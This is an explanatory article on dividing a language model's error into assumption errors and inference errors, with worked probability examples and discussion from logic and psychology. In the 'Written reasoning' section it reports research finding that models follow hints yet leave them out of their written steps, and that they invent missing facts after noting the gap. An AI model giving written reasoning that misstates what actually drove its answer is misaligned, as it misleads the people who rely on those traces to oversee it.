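# Splitting a Reasoning Model's Error into Assumption Errors and Inference Errors

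## What is the difference between a bad assumption and a bad inference?

A language model can go wrong by relying on something it was not told, which is an assumption error, or by reasoning badly from what it was told, which is an inference error. The split divides the model's average error into these two parts.

A user asks a model how long a train needs to travel 180 miles. In version A, the question includes the train's speed, 40 mph. The model multiplies instead of dividing and answers 7,200 hours, when the right answer is 4.5 hours. In version B, the question leaves out the speed. The train still travels at 40 mph, but the model can't know that. It assumes 60 mph, divides correctly and answers 3 hours.

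A grader who looks only at final answers would mark both versions wrong, but the two errors need very different fixes. In version A, the model has all the information it needs. A check of the units would catch the mistake, since multiplying miles by miles per hour does not give hours, and more practice on such problems might prevent it. Neither would help in version B, because the calculation is correct. The model needs the speed, or at least needs to detect that the speed is missing. It could then request the speed, give the answer as a formula (180 divided by the speed), or decline to answer.

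Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, score these responses from 0 to 100. Asking for the missing fact scores 100, giving a formula 75 and declining 50. A definite answer scores 25 if it openly states its assumption and 0 if it silently invents a value. They also trained Qwen3-14B on complete problems only, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 43% to 69%. Its average score on 274 problems with missing or conflicting information fell from 29.2 to 5.3, which means that more than three quarters of its responses silently invented something. A smaller Qwen3 model showed the same pattern. Part of the fall may be forgetting, since both models had earlier had some training on the team's own synthetic data. A Llama model without that earlier training scored close to zero before and after training on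 complete problems. Still, the Qwen3 results are evidence against the idea that a model that gets better at calculation also gets better at handling missing facts.

### Validity and soundness

Logicians make a similar distinction between validity and soundness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. For example, if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time machine, then all toasters are time machines. This argument is valid, but its premises are false, so it gives no reason to believe its conclusion.

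Version B is an argument of this kind. If the train did travel at a steady 60 mph, the trip would take 3 hours, so the step is valid, but the premise about the speed is false and the argument is unsound. In version A the premises are true and the step is invalid. (Logicians call every invalid argument unsound as well, so the word "unsound" alone does not tell the two versions apart.)

The distinction is less firm than the example suggests. Version A could also be described as a case where the model relied on a false premise, "time equals distance multiplied by speed", and applied it correctly. Similarly, some logicians accept the step from "Juan is a bachelor" to "Juan is not married" as valid only once an unstated premise about bachelors has been added. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem when they sorted models' mistakes on law questions in *Investigating the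 Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*. They concluded that a wrong conclusion from correct premises is essentially a wrong conclusion from incomplete ones, because the model may have failed to write down a premise it needed. So the split needs a convention about what counts as a premise. For word problems, the natural convention is to treat calculation, including the choice of operation, as part of the inference, which makes version A a bad inference.

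Longer solutions can contain both faults. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an algebra problem in which x/(3x − 7) equals 2/5. The model miscopies the fraction as 3/5, which is a bad assumption because the problem does not contain that premise. It then makes a bad inference, deriving 5x = 9x − 20 instead of 5x = 9x − 21. It solves its equation correctly and gets x = 5, but the right answer is 14. The final step is therefore a good inference from a wrong equation. The paper reports that automatic checkers have trouble with such steps because the earlier errors distort their judgement of the later ones.

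### Support and truth

A premise, or assumption, is a statement that an answer may rely on, such as "the train travels at 40 mph". It is supported if the question, or other evidence the model is supposed to use, states or implies it, and unsupported otherwise. The inference is the step from the premises to the conclusion.

The split judges an assumption by whether it is supported, whereas soundness in logic requires premises to be true. If the model had guessed 40 mph in version B, it would have correctly answered 4.5 hours, but with no more basis than it had for 60. An assumption can also be supported but false, if the question contains a misprint.

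| Case | Speed used | Supported? | True? | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 40 mph | yes | yes | 180 × 40 | 7,200 hours, wrong |
| Version B | 60 mph | no | no | 180 ÷ 60 | 3 hours, wrong |
| Version B, lucky guess | 40 mph | no | yes | 180 ÷ 40 | 4.5 hours, right |
| Misprinted question | 60 mph | yes | no | 180 ÷ 60 | 3 hours, wrong |

Lucky guesses occur in practice. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed facts needed to answer finance exam questions. One question originally gave an expected fall of 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point) in a bond's yield. The revised version omitted the figure and asked for the most likely size of the fall, with 10, 20, 25 and 30 as the options. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 and reported a confidence of 85. Its answer matched the answer key, although the remaining text gave no reason to choose 25 over the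 other options.

Whether a premise has support also depends on what counts as evidence. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added questions containing invented facts to school word problems and counted a fact as unsupported if it was not in the original problem. Asked for a total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question instead said that Jones sells each item for $3, it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. Across four models, the share of replies that pointed out the gap was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the invented fact was a usable number. Madiraju concedes that $42 is a reasonable reply to someone who is entitled to set the price, and that nobody had told the models to reject such premises. It is less reasonable when the number comes from a faulty search result.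 On a separate set of reading questions, models sometimes attributed the invented fact to the passage, which is harder to excuse as going along with the asker.

In the train example, the question is the only evidence, so 40 mph is supported in version A. A company whose system must answer only from its documents might reasonably define "supported" differently.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out steps before they answer, but the premises in those steps may not be the ones that determined the answer. In one common test, researchers slip a hint into the question and see whether the model mentions using it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research showing that models often follow the hint but leave it out of their steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs) acknowledged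 the hint less than 20% of the time. A model could likewise write "180 ÷ 60 = 3" when the 3 came from a similar problem in its training data.

A model can also note in its written steps that a premise is unsupported and still rely on it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that models which did well on solvable questions declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with too little information. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, on questions with missing premises. Afterwards, it recognised the gap in its written reasoning in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%. In the rest of those cases, it did the equivalent of writing "the speed is missing" and then assuming 60 mph.

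### Loss and expected loss

To measure a model's error, we give each answer a loss, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the answer is. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, though a grader could give a near miss of 4.6 hours a loss of 0.1. The expected loss is the average loss over all questions the model might face. With the simple scoring, a model that gets 20 of every 100 questions wrong has an expected loss of 0.2. The split divides that 0.2 between the answers that rely on something unsupported and all other answers.

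The result depends on the grader. In version B, one grader might accept the true time, 4.5 hours, while another might accept only a reply that recognises that the speed is missing. The lucky guess of 40 mph has a loss of 0 under the first grader and 1 under the second. Published tests differ in the same way. *RealFin* gave credit on its bond question for the number that matched the original, while Tong and colleagues give the lowest score to a reply that silently invents a value, regardless of its final answer.

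### Two senses of "hallucination"

In this split, a hallucination is an answer that relies on an unsupported premise, whether or not the answer is wrong. Most people now use the word for a plausible-sounding falsehood. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it in that common sense. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Those answers were false and had no basis, so they are hallucinations in both senses. They also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials one model answered 2 or 3, when the correct number is 1. They count this as a hallucination too, but the question contained the whole word, so if the model simply miscounted, the mistake belongs with version A. The lucky guess of 40 mph is a hallucination only in the split's sense, because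 it was unsupported but correct.

The split needs a sense of "hallucination" close to the older one. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers on automatic summaries then used it for content that the document did not support, even if it was correct. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) calls the correct kind "factual hallucination" and defends it where background knowledge improves the summary. That defence has some force for word problems too, since a model should not refuse the train question because it does not mention that an hour has 60 minutes.

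A more recent example is *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries. If a passage states that water has a smell, *FaithBench* counts a summary that calls water odourless as a hallucination, even though the summary is true. Liu and colleagues instead want every test to specify a reference for what is true, and they count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false by that reference. A claim that the reference leaves open is "unknown". If version B were a textbook exercise, with no real train behind it, a speed of 60 mph would be unknown in their scheme but a hallucination under the split.

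### Where the split comes from

Mishra and colleagues sorted models' mistakes by premise and conclusion in February 2025, before the split into assumption and inference errors was introduced. They studied answers to 175 questions on American civil procedure and included a category for right conclusions drawn from false premises. But they counted misapplying a legal rule as a premise error, while under the convention used for the train it would be a bad inference.

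Abdaljalil, Serpedin, Qaraqe and Kurban proposed the split in October 2025, in *Audit-of-Understanding*, where they wrote a model's expected loss as the sum of two terms. They wanted to reduce what they call reasoning-induced hallucinations, in which the steps look coherent but rest on unsupported assumptions. They thought earlier work had concentrated on false facts or on checking answers afterwards. Their method has the model list the assumptions a question seems to need, check each one for support, and reason only from those that pass. The split separates out the part of the error that this check is meant to remove. They tested the method on three sets of school mathematics problems, most of them not much harder than the one about the train.

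## How is the total error divided into two terms?

The split is a single equation:

R = E[L | H] × P(H) + E[L | not H] × P(not H)

The total risk R is the expected loss L over all questions. H is the event that an answer relies on at least one unsupported premise, and P(H) is its probability. E[L | H] is the average loss over only the answers where H occurs. R is the sum of the assumption error, E[L | H] × P(H), and the inference error, E[L | not H] × P(not H).

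### What the average covers

Q is the question, A\* is the correct answer and â is the model's answer. The loss L compares â with A\*, and the total risk is the expected, or average, loss E[L]. The average covers everything that can vary from one answer to the next.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population that nobody sees in full. R is the average over that population, so a test of 1,000 questions only estimates it.

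The same question can have different correct answers depending on facts it leaves out. Version B of the train problem doesn't give the speed, so the train could be travelling at 40 mph or 50 mph.

The model's answer varies because models usually choose their words partly at random. Given version B ten times, a model might produce six replies that assume 60 mph and four that request the speed. H is therefore a property of each answer rather than of the question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly describes a test score as the result of drawing a question from a pool and then an answer from the model.

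Some systems also run an audit, which checks premises for support before the model answers. The audit can make mistakes, and it might accept the 60 mph figure on one run and reject it on the next. The average includes that variation too.

### The derivation

The paper that proposed the split states it as Lemma 1 and proves it in a few lines using indicators. An indicator is a variable that equals 1 when an event occurs and 0 when it does not. I(H) is the indicator of H, and I(not H) is the indicator of its opposite.

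Every answer either relies on an unsupported premise or does not, so exactly one of the two indicators equals 1:

I(H) + I(not H) = 1

Multiply both sides by the loss:

L = L × I(H) + L × I(not H)

For any single answer, at least one of the terms on the right is zero. If the model assumes 60 mph and wrongly answers 3 hours, H occurs and the equation becomes 1 = 1 + 0. If it has the speed but multiplies 180 by 40, H does not occur and the equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1. For a correct answer, the equation is 0 = 0 + 0.

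Next, take the expectation of both sides. The expectation of a sum always equals the sum of the expectations, so

E[L] = E[L × I(H)] + E[L × I(not H)]

This already divides the risk in two. The last step rewrites each part as an average loss multiplied by a probability. E[L × I(H)] is an average over all answers, in which any answer without an unsupported premise counts as zero. E[L | H] adds up the same losses but divides by a smaller number, since it counts only the answers where H occurs. If those make up 30% of all answers, E[L | H] has to be multiplied by 0.3 to get back to the average over all of them. In general,

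E[L × I(H)] = E[L | H] × P(H)

The same holds for "not H", and substituting both into the previous line gives the split. Devadas and Lehman (2005) prove this last step in *Notes for Recitation 22* by summing over the individual outcomes. Some textbooks and the lecture notes *Conditional probability and conditional expectation* instead define E[L | H] as E[L × I(H)] divided by P(H).

Lemma 1 is thus the law of total expectation, a standard theorem, applied to a model's loss. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare presents the theorem as a way to "divide and conquer" by finding the average in each scenario, weighting it by the scenario's probability, and adding the results. Students use it to work out an unknown average from pieces that are easier to calculate. With language models, the average is usually easier to estimate than the pieces. A grader can estimate R just by marking the answers, but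 estimating the pieces also requires someone to label each answer for H.

### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and each answer has a loss of 1 if wrong and 0 if right. In 300 answers, the model relies on an unsupported premise, and 60% of these (180) are wrong. In the other 700 it does not, and 10% of these (70) are wrong. Treating these frequencies as the true probabilities,

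R = 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25

The formula contains four quantities. P(H) is how often the model relies on something unsupported, here 0.30. E[L | H] is how bad its answers are on average when it does, here 0.60. P(not H) is how often everything the answer relies on has support, which is always 1 minus P(H), here 0.70. E[L | not H] is how bad the answers are on average in that case, here 0.10.

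Of the 300 answers with an unsupported premise, 120 are right. Some may be lucky guesses, like 40 mph in version B. Others may rely on a fact that the model knew but the question left out. These 120 answers count towards P(H) but add nothing to the risk, so P(H) is 0.30 while the assumption error is only 0.18.

The assumption error makes up 72% of the total risk (0.18 out of 0.25), although H occurs in only 30% of the answers. Dividing 72 by 30 gives a ratio of 2.4. *When Irregularity Helps* (2026), a study of how neural networks learn verb forms, calls this a disparity ratio and uses it to find kinds of verb with more than their share of the mistakes. The ratio also equals 0.60 divided by 0.25, so an answer with an unsupported premise is 2.4 times as likely to be wrong as the average answer.

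Very different models can have the same total risk. The table compares the model above with three others, each on 1,000 questions.

| Model | Answers with an unsupported premise | Other answers | Assumption error | Inference error | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300, of which 60% wrong | 700, of which 10% wrong | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Mostly assumption error | 500, of which 48% wrong | 500, of which 2% wrong | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
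| Mostly inference error | 100, of which 70% wrong | 900, of which 20% wrong | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Frequent but cheap assumptions | 600, of which 5% wrong | 400, of which 55% wrong | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

All four models have the same accuracy, 75%, so ranking them by accuracy would not separate them. The model with mostly assumption error is nearly perfect when it has the facts it needs, but half its answers rely on an unsupported premise. The model with mostly inference error rarely relies on unsupported premises, and most of its mistakes resemble version A of the train problem. The model in the last row relies on unsupported premises more often than any of the others, but they add very little to its error. This could happen if most of those premises were everyday truths, such as the number of days in a week.

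R and P(H) alone generally don't determine the split. Since no loss is greater than 1, the assumption error can't exceed P(H), and the inference error can't exceed P(not H). For the model with mostly inference error, P(H) is 0.10, so the assumption error must lie between 0 and 0.10. For the original model, these limits don't narrow the range. Its 250 wrong answers could all be among the 300 with an unsupported premise, or none of them could be, so the assumption error could be anything from 0 to 0.25. To narrow the range, someone has to label H for the same answers that the grader marked right or wrong.

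### The equation holds for any event

The proof used only the fact that H either occurs or does not. Meyer (2013), in *Total Expectation*, gives the same formula for any event and the average of any quantity. Devadas and Lehman illustrate it with a fair die. The average even roll is 4 and the average odd roll is 3, so the average roll is 4 × ½ + 3 × ½ = 3.5.

The assumption error and the inference error add up exactly to the model's risk, but this doesn't show that they identify the causes of its mistakes. A split by day of the week would add up just as exactly. If the original model answered 140 of its 1,000 questions on a Tuesday and got 35 of them wrong, its "Tuesday error" would be 0.035 and its error on other days would be 0.215. These sum to 0.25, but that is no reason to conclude that Tuesdays caused 14% of the mistakes.

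So no experiment could confirm or refute Lemma 1. If a researcher's two terms didn't add up to the total, the researcher would have miscounted. By contrast, the two-part formula in *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on a model's error, which holds only under certain assumptions and may be well above the actual error. Lemma 1 needs no assumptions about how the model works or how hard the questions are. It holds even if the model can decline to answer for a fixed penalty, as long as that penalty counts as a loss.

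Everything the split can reveal about a model therefore comes from the definition of H. Suppose H meant "the answer is false", which is close to the common sense of "hallucination". In the example, P(H) would be 0.25, every answer with H would have a loss of 1, and every other answer would have a loss of 0:

R = 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25

The equation is still correct, but it is now useless because the "inference error" would be zero for every model. Multiplying 180 by 40 would count as an assumption error.

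Less drastic changes matter too. Suppose one researcher lets the original model rely on everyday facts, such as that an hour has 60 minutes, and gets the figures above. A stricter researcher counts these facts as unsupported unless the question states them, which moves 500 of the 700 other answers into H, including 30 of the 70 wrong ones. P(H) rises from 0.30 to 0.80, the assumption error rises from 0.18 to 0.21, and the inference error falls from 0.07 to 0.04, although the model's answers are the same.

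The name "inference error" is also imprecise, because the term includes every loss on answers without an unsupported premise, whatever the cause. For example, the wrong answer to the misprinted train question counts as inference error even though the division was correct.

### When H never or always occurs

If the model never relies on an unsupported premise, P(H) is 0 and E[L | H] has no answers to average over. Its definition would require dividing by zero, so Devadas and Lehman state the theorem only for events with nonzero probability. The version with indicators avoids this because I(H) is 0 with probability 1, so E[L × I(H)] is 0 and the whole risk is inference error.

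Tests can come close to this case. Suppose a model relies on an unsupported premise in only 3 of 1,000 answers, and 2 of those are wrong. The estimate of E[L | H] is 67%, but it rests on three answers, and a different grade on one of them would change it to 33% or 100%. The estimate of the assumption error is 0.002, and regrading all three answers could raise it to at most 0.003. We can therefore know that the assumption error is small even when we know very little about E[L | H].

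At the other extreme, P(H) is 1 and the whole risk is assumption error. This could happen if the definition is so strict that every answer counts as relying on some unstated everyday fact. It would also happen if a model that always invents missing values were tested only on questions with missing facts. If the model also made an arithmetic mistake, the loss on that answer would still count as assumption error. At either extreme, the split adds no information about the losses beyond R.

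### Shares of the risk and error rates

In the example, an assumption error of 0.18 means that 180 of the 1,000 answers both rely on an unsupported premise and are wrong. This is easy to confuse with the error rate among only the answers that rely on an unsupported premise, which is 60%.

The 60% and 10% are error rates, each calculated within its own group of answers. The 0.18 and 0.07 are parts of the total risk, both calculated over all 1,000 answers. Only the parts can be added, because they have the same denominator.

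Researchers in other fields face the same choice. *SCRIBE* (2026), a method for evaluating speech recognition in Indian languages, reports separate error rates for categories such as punctuation and numerals. It divides the number of errors in each category by the same total, so the rates add up to an overall error rate and a few mistakes in a rare category don't produce an alarmingly high rate.

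In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) study classifiers that can reject a case when their confidence is low. A common measure, selective risk, divides the errors on accepted cases by the number of accepted cases. They propose dividing by the number of all cases instead, and call the result generalized risk. In the example, a system that accepted exactly the 700 answers without an unsupported premise would have a selective risk of 0.10 and a generalized risk of 0.07, which is the inference error. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six data sets, summarising each risk measure over all possible cut-offs for acceptance. On five of the six data sets, their measure gave a substantially different ranking from existing measures.

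Rates and shares can also rank language models differently. In the table, the model with mostly inference error is wrong in 70% of the answers where it relies on an unsupported premise, compared with 48% for the model with mostly assumption error. But the first model gives far fewer such answers, so its assumption error is 0.07, compared with 0.24 for the second. The rate is what a user needs after spotting an unsupported premise in an answer, while a developer needs the share to know how much of the total loss occurs in such answers.

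With partial credit, E[L | H] and E[L | not H] are average losses rather than error rates. Suppose the original model's 70 wrong answers without an unsupported premise were all near misses that a grader gave a loss of 0.1 each. The inference error would fall from 0.07 to 0.007 and the total risk to 0.187. The assumption error would stay at 0.18 but make up 96% of the total.

The shares also depend on the mix of questions. Suppose the original model moves from a setting where people often leave out facts to one where they seldom do, and P(H) falls from 0.30 to 0.10. If it is still wrong in 60% of the answers with an unsupported premise and 10% of the others, then

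R = 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15

Most of the risk is now inference error, although neither error rate has changed. A split measured on carefully written exam questions may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model's errors divide on its users' questions.

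## When does an answer count as resting on an unsupported assumption?

H is the event that an answer relies on an unsupported premise, so splitting the error requires a test for "relies on". Abdaljalil and colleagues provide one in two definitions. Definition 1 identifies the premises an answer needs, and under Definition 2, H occurs if any of those premises is unsupported. The test gives sensible results for the train questions, but it misses some unsupported assumptions and does not specify what counts as a premise.

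### The two definitions

The definitions start from a list of premises. In the paper's method, the model writes this list before it answers. Each premise is a variable that can take different values. For version B of the train problem, the list might contain the length of the trip, the train's speed and the train's colour. The question gives only the length of the trip, 180 miles.

Let g be a set of values, one for each premise on the list, such as 180 miles, 60 mph and blue. K(a | Q, g) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question Q when the premises have those values.

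A support set is a group of premises whose values settle how the model answers. Formally, S is a support set if

K(a | Q, g) = K(a | Q, g′) for every answer a

whenever g and g′ agree on all the premises in S. The whole list is always a support set. Length and speed together are also a support set, because changing the colour makes no difference. The length alone is not, because the model answers 4.5 hours at 40 mph and 3 hours at 60 mph.

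A smallest support set is one that stops being a support set if we remove any premise. Some lists have several, so we define the dependence set, which the paper calls the "reasoning trace", as the premises that appear in every smallest support set. In the example, length and speed form the only smallest support set, so they make up the dependence set.

H occurs if the dependence set contains at least one unsupported premise. The speed is such a premise, so H occurs in version B. The colour is unsupported too, but the answer does not depend on it.

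The paper formally defines unsupported premises as those its audit rejects. Taken literally, this means that if the audit wrongly accepted 60 mph, an answer based on that speed would not count towards H. So H has to refer to premises that really are unsupported, whether or not the audit rejects them.

Definition 1 also compares the probabilities of all possible answers, so every reply to a question has the same dependence set. Suppose a model assumes 60 mph in six of ten replies and requests the speed in the other four. The assumed speed affects these probabilities, so H would occur in all ten. Applying the test to each reply separately makes more sense. The six replies rely on 60 mph, while the four requests rely only on the speed being missing, which the question supports.

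### What the values refer to

The value of a premise could mean its true value or the value the model uses. If it means the true value, no premise makes any difference, because the model responds only to the question. In version B, the model has no access to the train's true speed, so its answers would not change if the train sped up from 40 to 50 mph and the question stayed the same. They also would not change if the trip were really 190 miles long and the question still gave 180. The dependence set would therefore always be empty, and H would never occur.

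The values must therefore be the ones the model assumes. If it assumed 40 mph instead of 60, it would answer 4.5 hours instead of 3, so its answer depends on the assumed speed. The definition then works, but it is harder to apply because nobody can directly observe what a model assumes.

The label "supported" also has to apply to a particular value. If the question says 40 mph and the model misreads it as 60, the model's value is unsupported even though the question gives a speed.

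The test misses some guesses. Suppose a model never settles on a speed but averages over the possible speeds. It treats 60 mph as more likely than 40, so it gives the most likely answer, 3 hours. No single value of the speed changes its answer, so H does not occur, even though the answer rests on an unsupported belief about which speeds are likely. The paper's formula for ordinary prompting is this kind of average, taken over all the premises. Taken literally, the formula implies that ordinary prompting never produces H and leaves no assumption error for the audit to remove. The test would detect such a guess only if the list included a premise like "60 mph is the most likely speed".

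### Premises that overlap

If every combination of premise values is possible, there is only one smallest support set. To prove this, suppose S and T are both support sets, and let g and g′ be any two combinations that agree on the premises S and T share. A third combination, h, has the values from g for the premises in S and from g′ for all the others.

- h agrees with g on S, so the model answers the same way under h and g.
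- h agrees with g′ on T. Premises in T but not in S have their values from g′, and on premises in both sets g and g′ agree anyway. So the model answers the same way under h and g′.

The model therefore answers the same way under g and g′, so the shared premises are themselves a support set. If S and T are both smallest support sets, neither can contain a smaller one, so the shared premises must be all of S and all of T, and S = T.

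Abdaljalil and colleagues note that smallest support sets "need not be unique". By this proof, that can happen only if some combinations are impossible.

Suppose the model lists the train's speed and the time it takes to cover a mile. A speed of 60 mph always goes with one minute per mile, and 40 mph with a minute and a half. Length and speed together determine the answer, and so do length and time per mile, so there are two smallest support sets. The only premise in both is the length, which is supported. H therefore does not occur, and the loss counts as inference error even though the model invented the speed. If the list contained only the speed and the time per mile, the dependence set would be empty. The proof fails here because h might combine 60 mph with a minute and a half per mile, which is impossible.

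The paper's prompt tells the model to avoid redundant statements, which should make such cases less common. But premises can also overlap in less obvious ways, as "the train is an express" and "the train travels at 60 mph" might. (Redundant premises also cause trouble for the paper's limit on the harm from an imperfect audit.)

The definition can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a question gives a speed of 40 mph and states that the line is open, and the model correctly answers 4.5 hours. If it had thought the line was closed, it would have assumed a replacement bus going 20 mph. Definition 1 covers every combination of values, including those in which the line is closed, so the speed of the bus is in the dependence set and H occurs, even though the answer had nothing to do with a bus.

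We could fix both problems by holding the supported premises at the values the question gives, varying only the unsupported ones, and counting H if the model's answer changes. Varying the train's speed and its time per mile together changes the answer, so H occurs. H does not occur in the bus example, because varying the bus's speed while the line stays open doesn't change the answer.

### Premises missing from the list

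A premise that is not on the list cannot trigger H. If the model lists the length of the trip but omits the speed, and then assumes 60 mph, the list contains no unsupported premise and the loss counts as inference error. A model that lists fewer assumptions can therefore appear to make fewer assumption errors. The paper's prompt encourages short lists because it calls for a minimal set of items with trivial ones left out. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited in checking unstated assumptions that a correct answer needs.

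No list could include everything an answer takes for granted. In *Logical Thinking*, Johnson-Laird (1985) gives the example of a murder suspect with an alibi. Someone stabbed the victim in a cinema during an afternoon showing of *Bambi*, while the suspect was on a train to Edinburgh. It seems to follow that the suspect is innocent, but this relies on several premises that hardly anyone would write down, such as that trains to Edinburgh have no cinemas on board and do not pass through cinemas.

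If annotators are allowed to add any missing premise after reading the answer, they can turn every bad inference into a good one.

### Turning a bad inference into a bad assumption

In version A, the model multiplied instead of dividing. Its answer would follow from its premises if an annotator added the premise "if the trip is 180 miles long and the speed is 40 mph, the trip takes 7,200 hours".

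The same trick turns any bad inference into an assumption error, by adding the premise "if the existing premises are true, then the conclusion is true" to the list. The inference is now valid, but the question does not support the added premise. Doing this to a good inference makes no difference, because the added premise is true by logic or arithmetic alone, so every question supports it.

In the example with 1,000 questions, the model gave 70 wrong answers that did not rely on an unsupported premise. If all 70 came from bad inferences, the trick would raise the assumption error from 0.18 to 0.25 and reduce the inference error to zero.

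Under Definition 1, the list could include "how to calculate the time from the length and the speed", with "divide" and "multiply" as its possible values. Version A would then depend on an unsupported premise. The paper uses a prompt for "assumptions, facts, or subgoals", so one model might list the choice of operation and another might not.

Philosophers who study arguments similarly disagree over whether an "if... then" premise of this kind is hidden in an argument or added by the person analysing it, as *The Problem of Missing Premises* describes. In 1995, Dan Levi proposed the more radical view that the problem arises only because analysts insist on setting out every argument as premises and a conclusion.

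### Carroll's tortoise

A short dialogue by Lewis Carroll, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), shows what happens if we try to turn every inference into a premise. The Tortoise picks out a step from Euclid's geometry, and Achilles writes it down:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a particular triangle each equal a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

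The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. It says it has not yet accepted C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept C, and it does, but it still does not accept Z, because it has not yet accepted D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It accepts D as well, and then they need E. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand steps and they are no closer to Z.

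Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that no logician responded to the dialogue during Carroll's lifetime. It is now a classic in the philosophy of logic. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* gives the usual moral, which is that we have to grant modus ponens (the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q") as a rule of inference because otherwise we can never reach a conclusion.

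So some part of reasoning must be inference, however many premises we add. But this does not determine where assumption ends and inference begins, because an annotator who redescribes version A needs to add only one premise and can then rely on modus ponens like everyone else.

### Henle on human errors

Psychologists have had the same difficulty with people. Henle (1962), in *On the relation between logic and thinking*, argued that apparent errors in people's logic often come from altered premises. For example, someone hears that all express trains are blue and that a certain train is blue, and concludes that it is an express. The conclusion doesn't follow from what the person heard, but it does follow if the person took the first statement to mean also that all blue trains are expresses. In 1978 Henle wrote, "I have never found errors which could be unambiguously attributed to faulty reasoning."

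Johnson-Laird quotes this remark and replies that errors are too easy to explain away like this. No independent rules seem to exist for deciding whether a mistake comes from bad logic or from something else.

The evidence on reversed premises, as with the blue trains, is mixed. Dickstein (1978), in *Error processes in syllogistic reasoning*, studied syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises about all, some or none of a class. Of the 64 possible pairs of premises, 45 do not allow a conclusion of the required kind. Reversing a premise can explain the usual mistake on only 13 of these. On the other 32, people in an earlier experiment were right just 27.9% of the time, so a large share of errors needs another explanation.

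Dickstein proposed several sources of error, including a failure to consider all the possibilities. Another is that people wrongly assume both premises are about the same trains in arguments such as "some trains are late, and some blue vehicles are trains, so some blue vehicles are late". He points out that the conclusion does follow under this assumption, so even this error could be good reasoning from an unstated premise. His results count against one version of Henle's explanation, but they cannot rule out every version. Psychologists still hadn't settled the question decades later, when Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) counted 12 competing theories in *Theories of the Syllogism*.

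Attributing an added premise to a reasoner is more credible if the premise also predicts what the reasoner does on other problems. If a model multiplies in version A but divides correctly in similar problems, it probably made a slip. If it multiplies every time and gives "time equals distance times speed" when asked for the formula, it is reasonable to say that it relies on a false premise.

### Where to draw the line

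The convention for splitting errors must be fixed before anyone looks at the answers. For word problems, it could limit premises to facts about the case, such as the train's speed, and facts about the world, such as the number of minutes in an hour. The choice of formula would stay part of the inference, as in the train example. An annotator could add an unstated premise only if it was such a fact and the answer needed it, not just because it would make the inference valid. "The train travels at 60 mph" would qualify, but "if the trip is 180 miles long and the speed is 40 mph, it takes 7,200 hours" would not. The convention would also need to list the everyday facts that any answer may use.

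The source paper's audit prompt instructs the model to accept what the question states or makes "clearly inferable" and to use no outside knowledge, but it has no rule for formulas.

One drawback of this convention is that using a wrongly learned formula counts as an inference error, even though giving the model the right formula might fix the mistake. Other subjects need further conventions. In law, for example, inventing a legal rule could count as relying on an unsupported premise.

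In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) show how much the choice of premises can matter. They studied solutions to logic problems in which people had written out each step and cited its premises. A language model translated the steps into formal logic, and a program checked whether each one followed. Of the 1,305 steps it checked, 230 did not follow from the cited premises, but 191 of those did follow when the program could use all the premises in the problem. This lowered the apparent rate of bad inferences from 17.6% to 3.0% for the same steps.

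In one problem, the first premise was that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and the second was that he belonged to two named parliaments. The writer concluded that some German politician had belonged to both, but cited only the second premise.

Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 steps by hand. They attributed 11 to the translation, 7 to mistakes in the data set and 21 to human reasoning errors. Some of those 21 are not inference errors under the split, because they introduced information the premises did not contain.

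### Mentioning a premise and using it

A model can mention an unsupported premise without relying on it. It might write "suppose the train travels at 60 mph", notice that the question gives no speed, and ask for it. In a proof by contradiction, the model deliberately assumes something false to show that it cannot be true. A check that counted every unsupported statement in the written steps would record H in both cases. Conversely, a model that replies "3 hours" without showing steps has used a speed it never mentioned.

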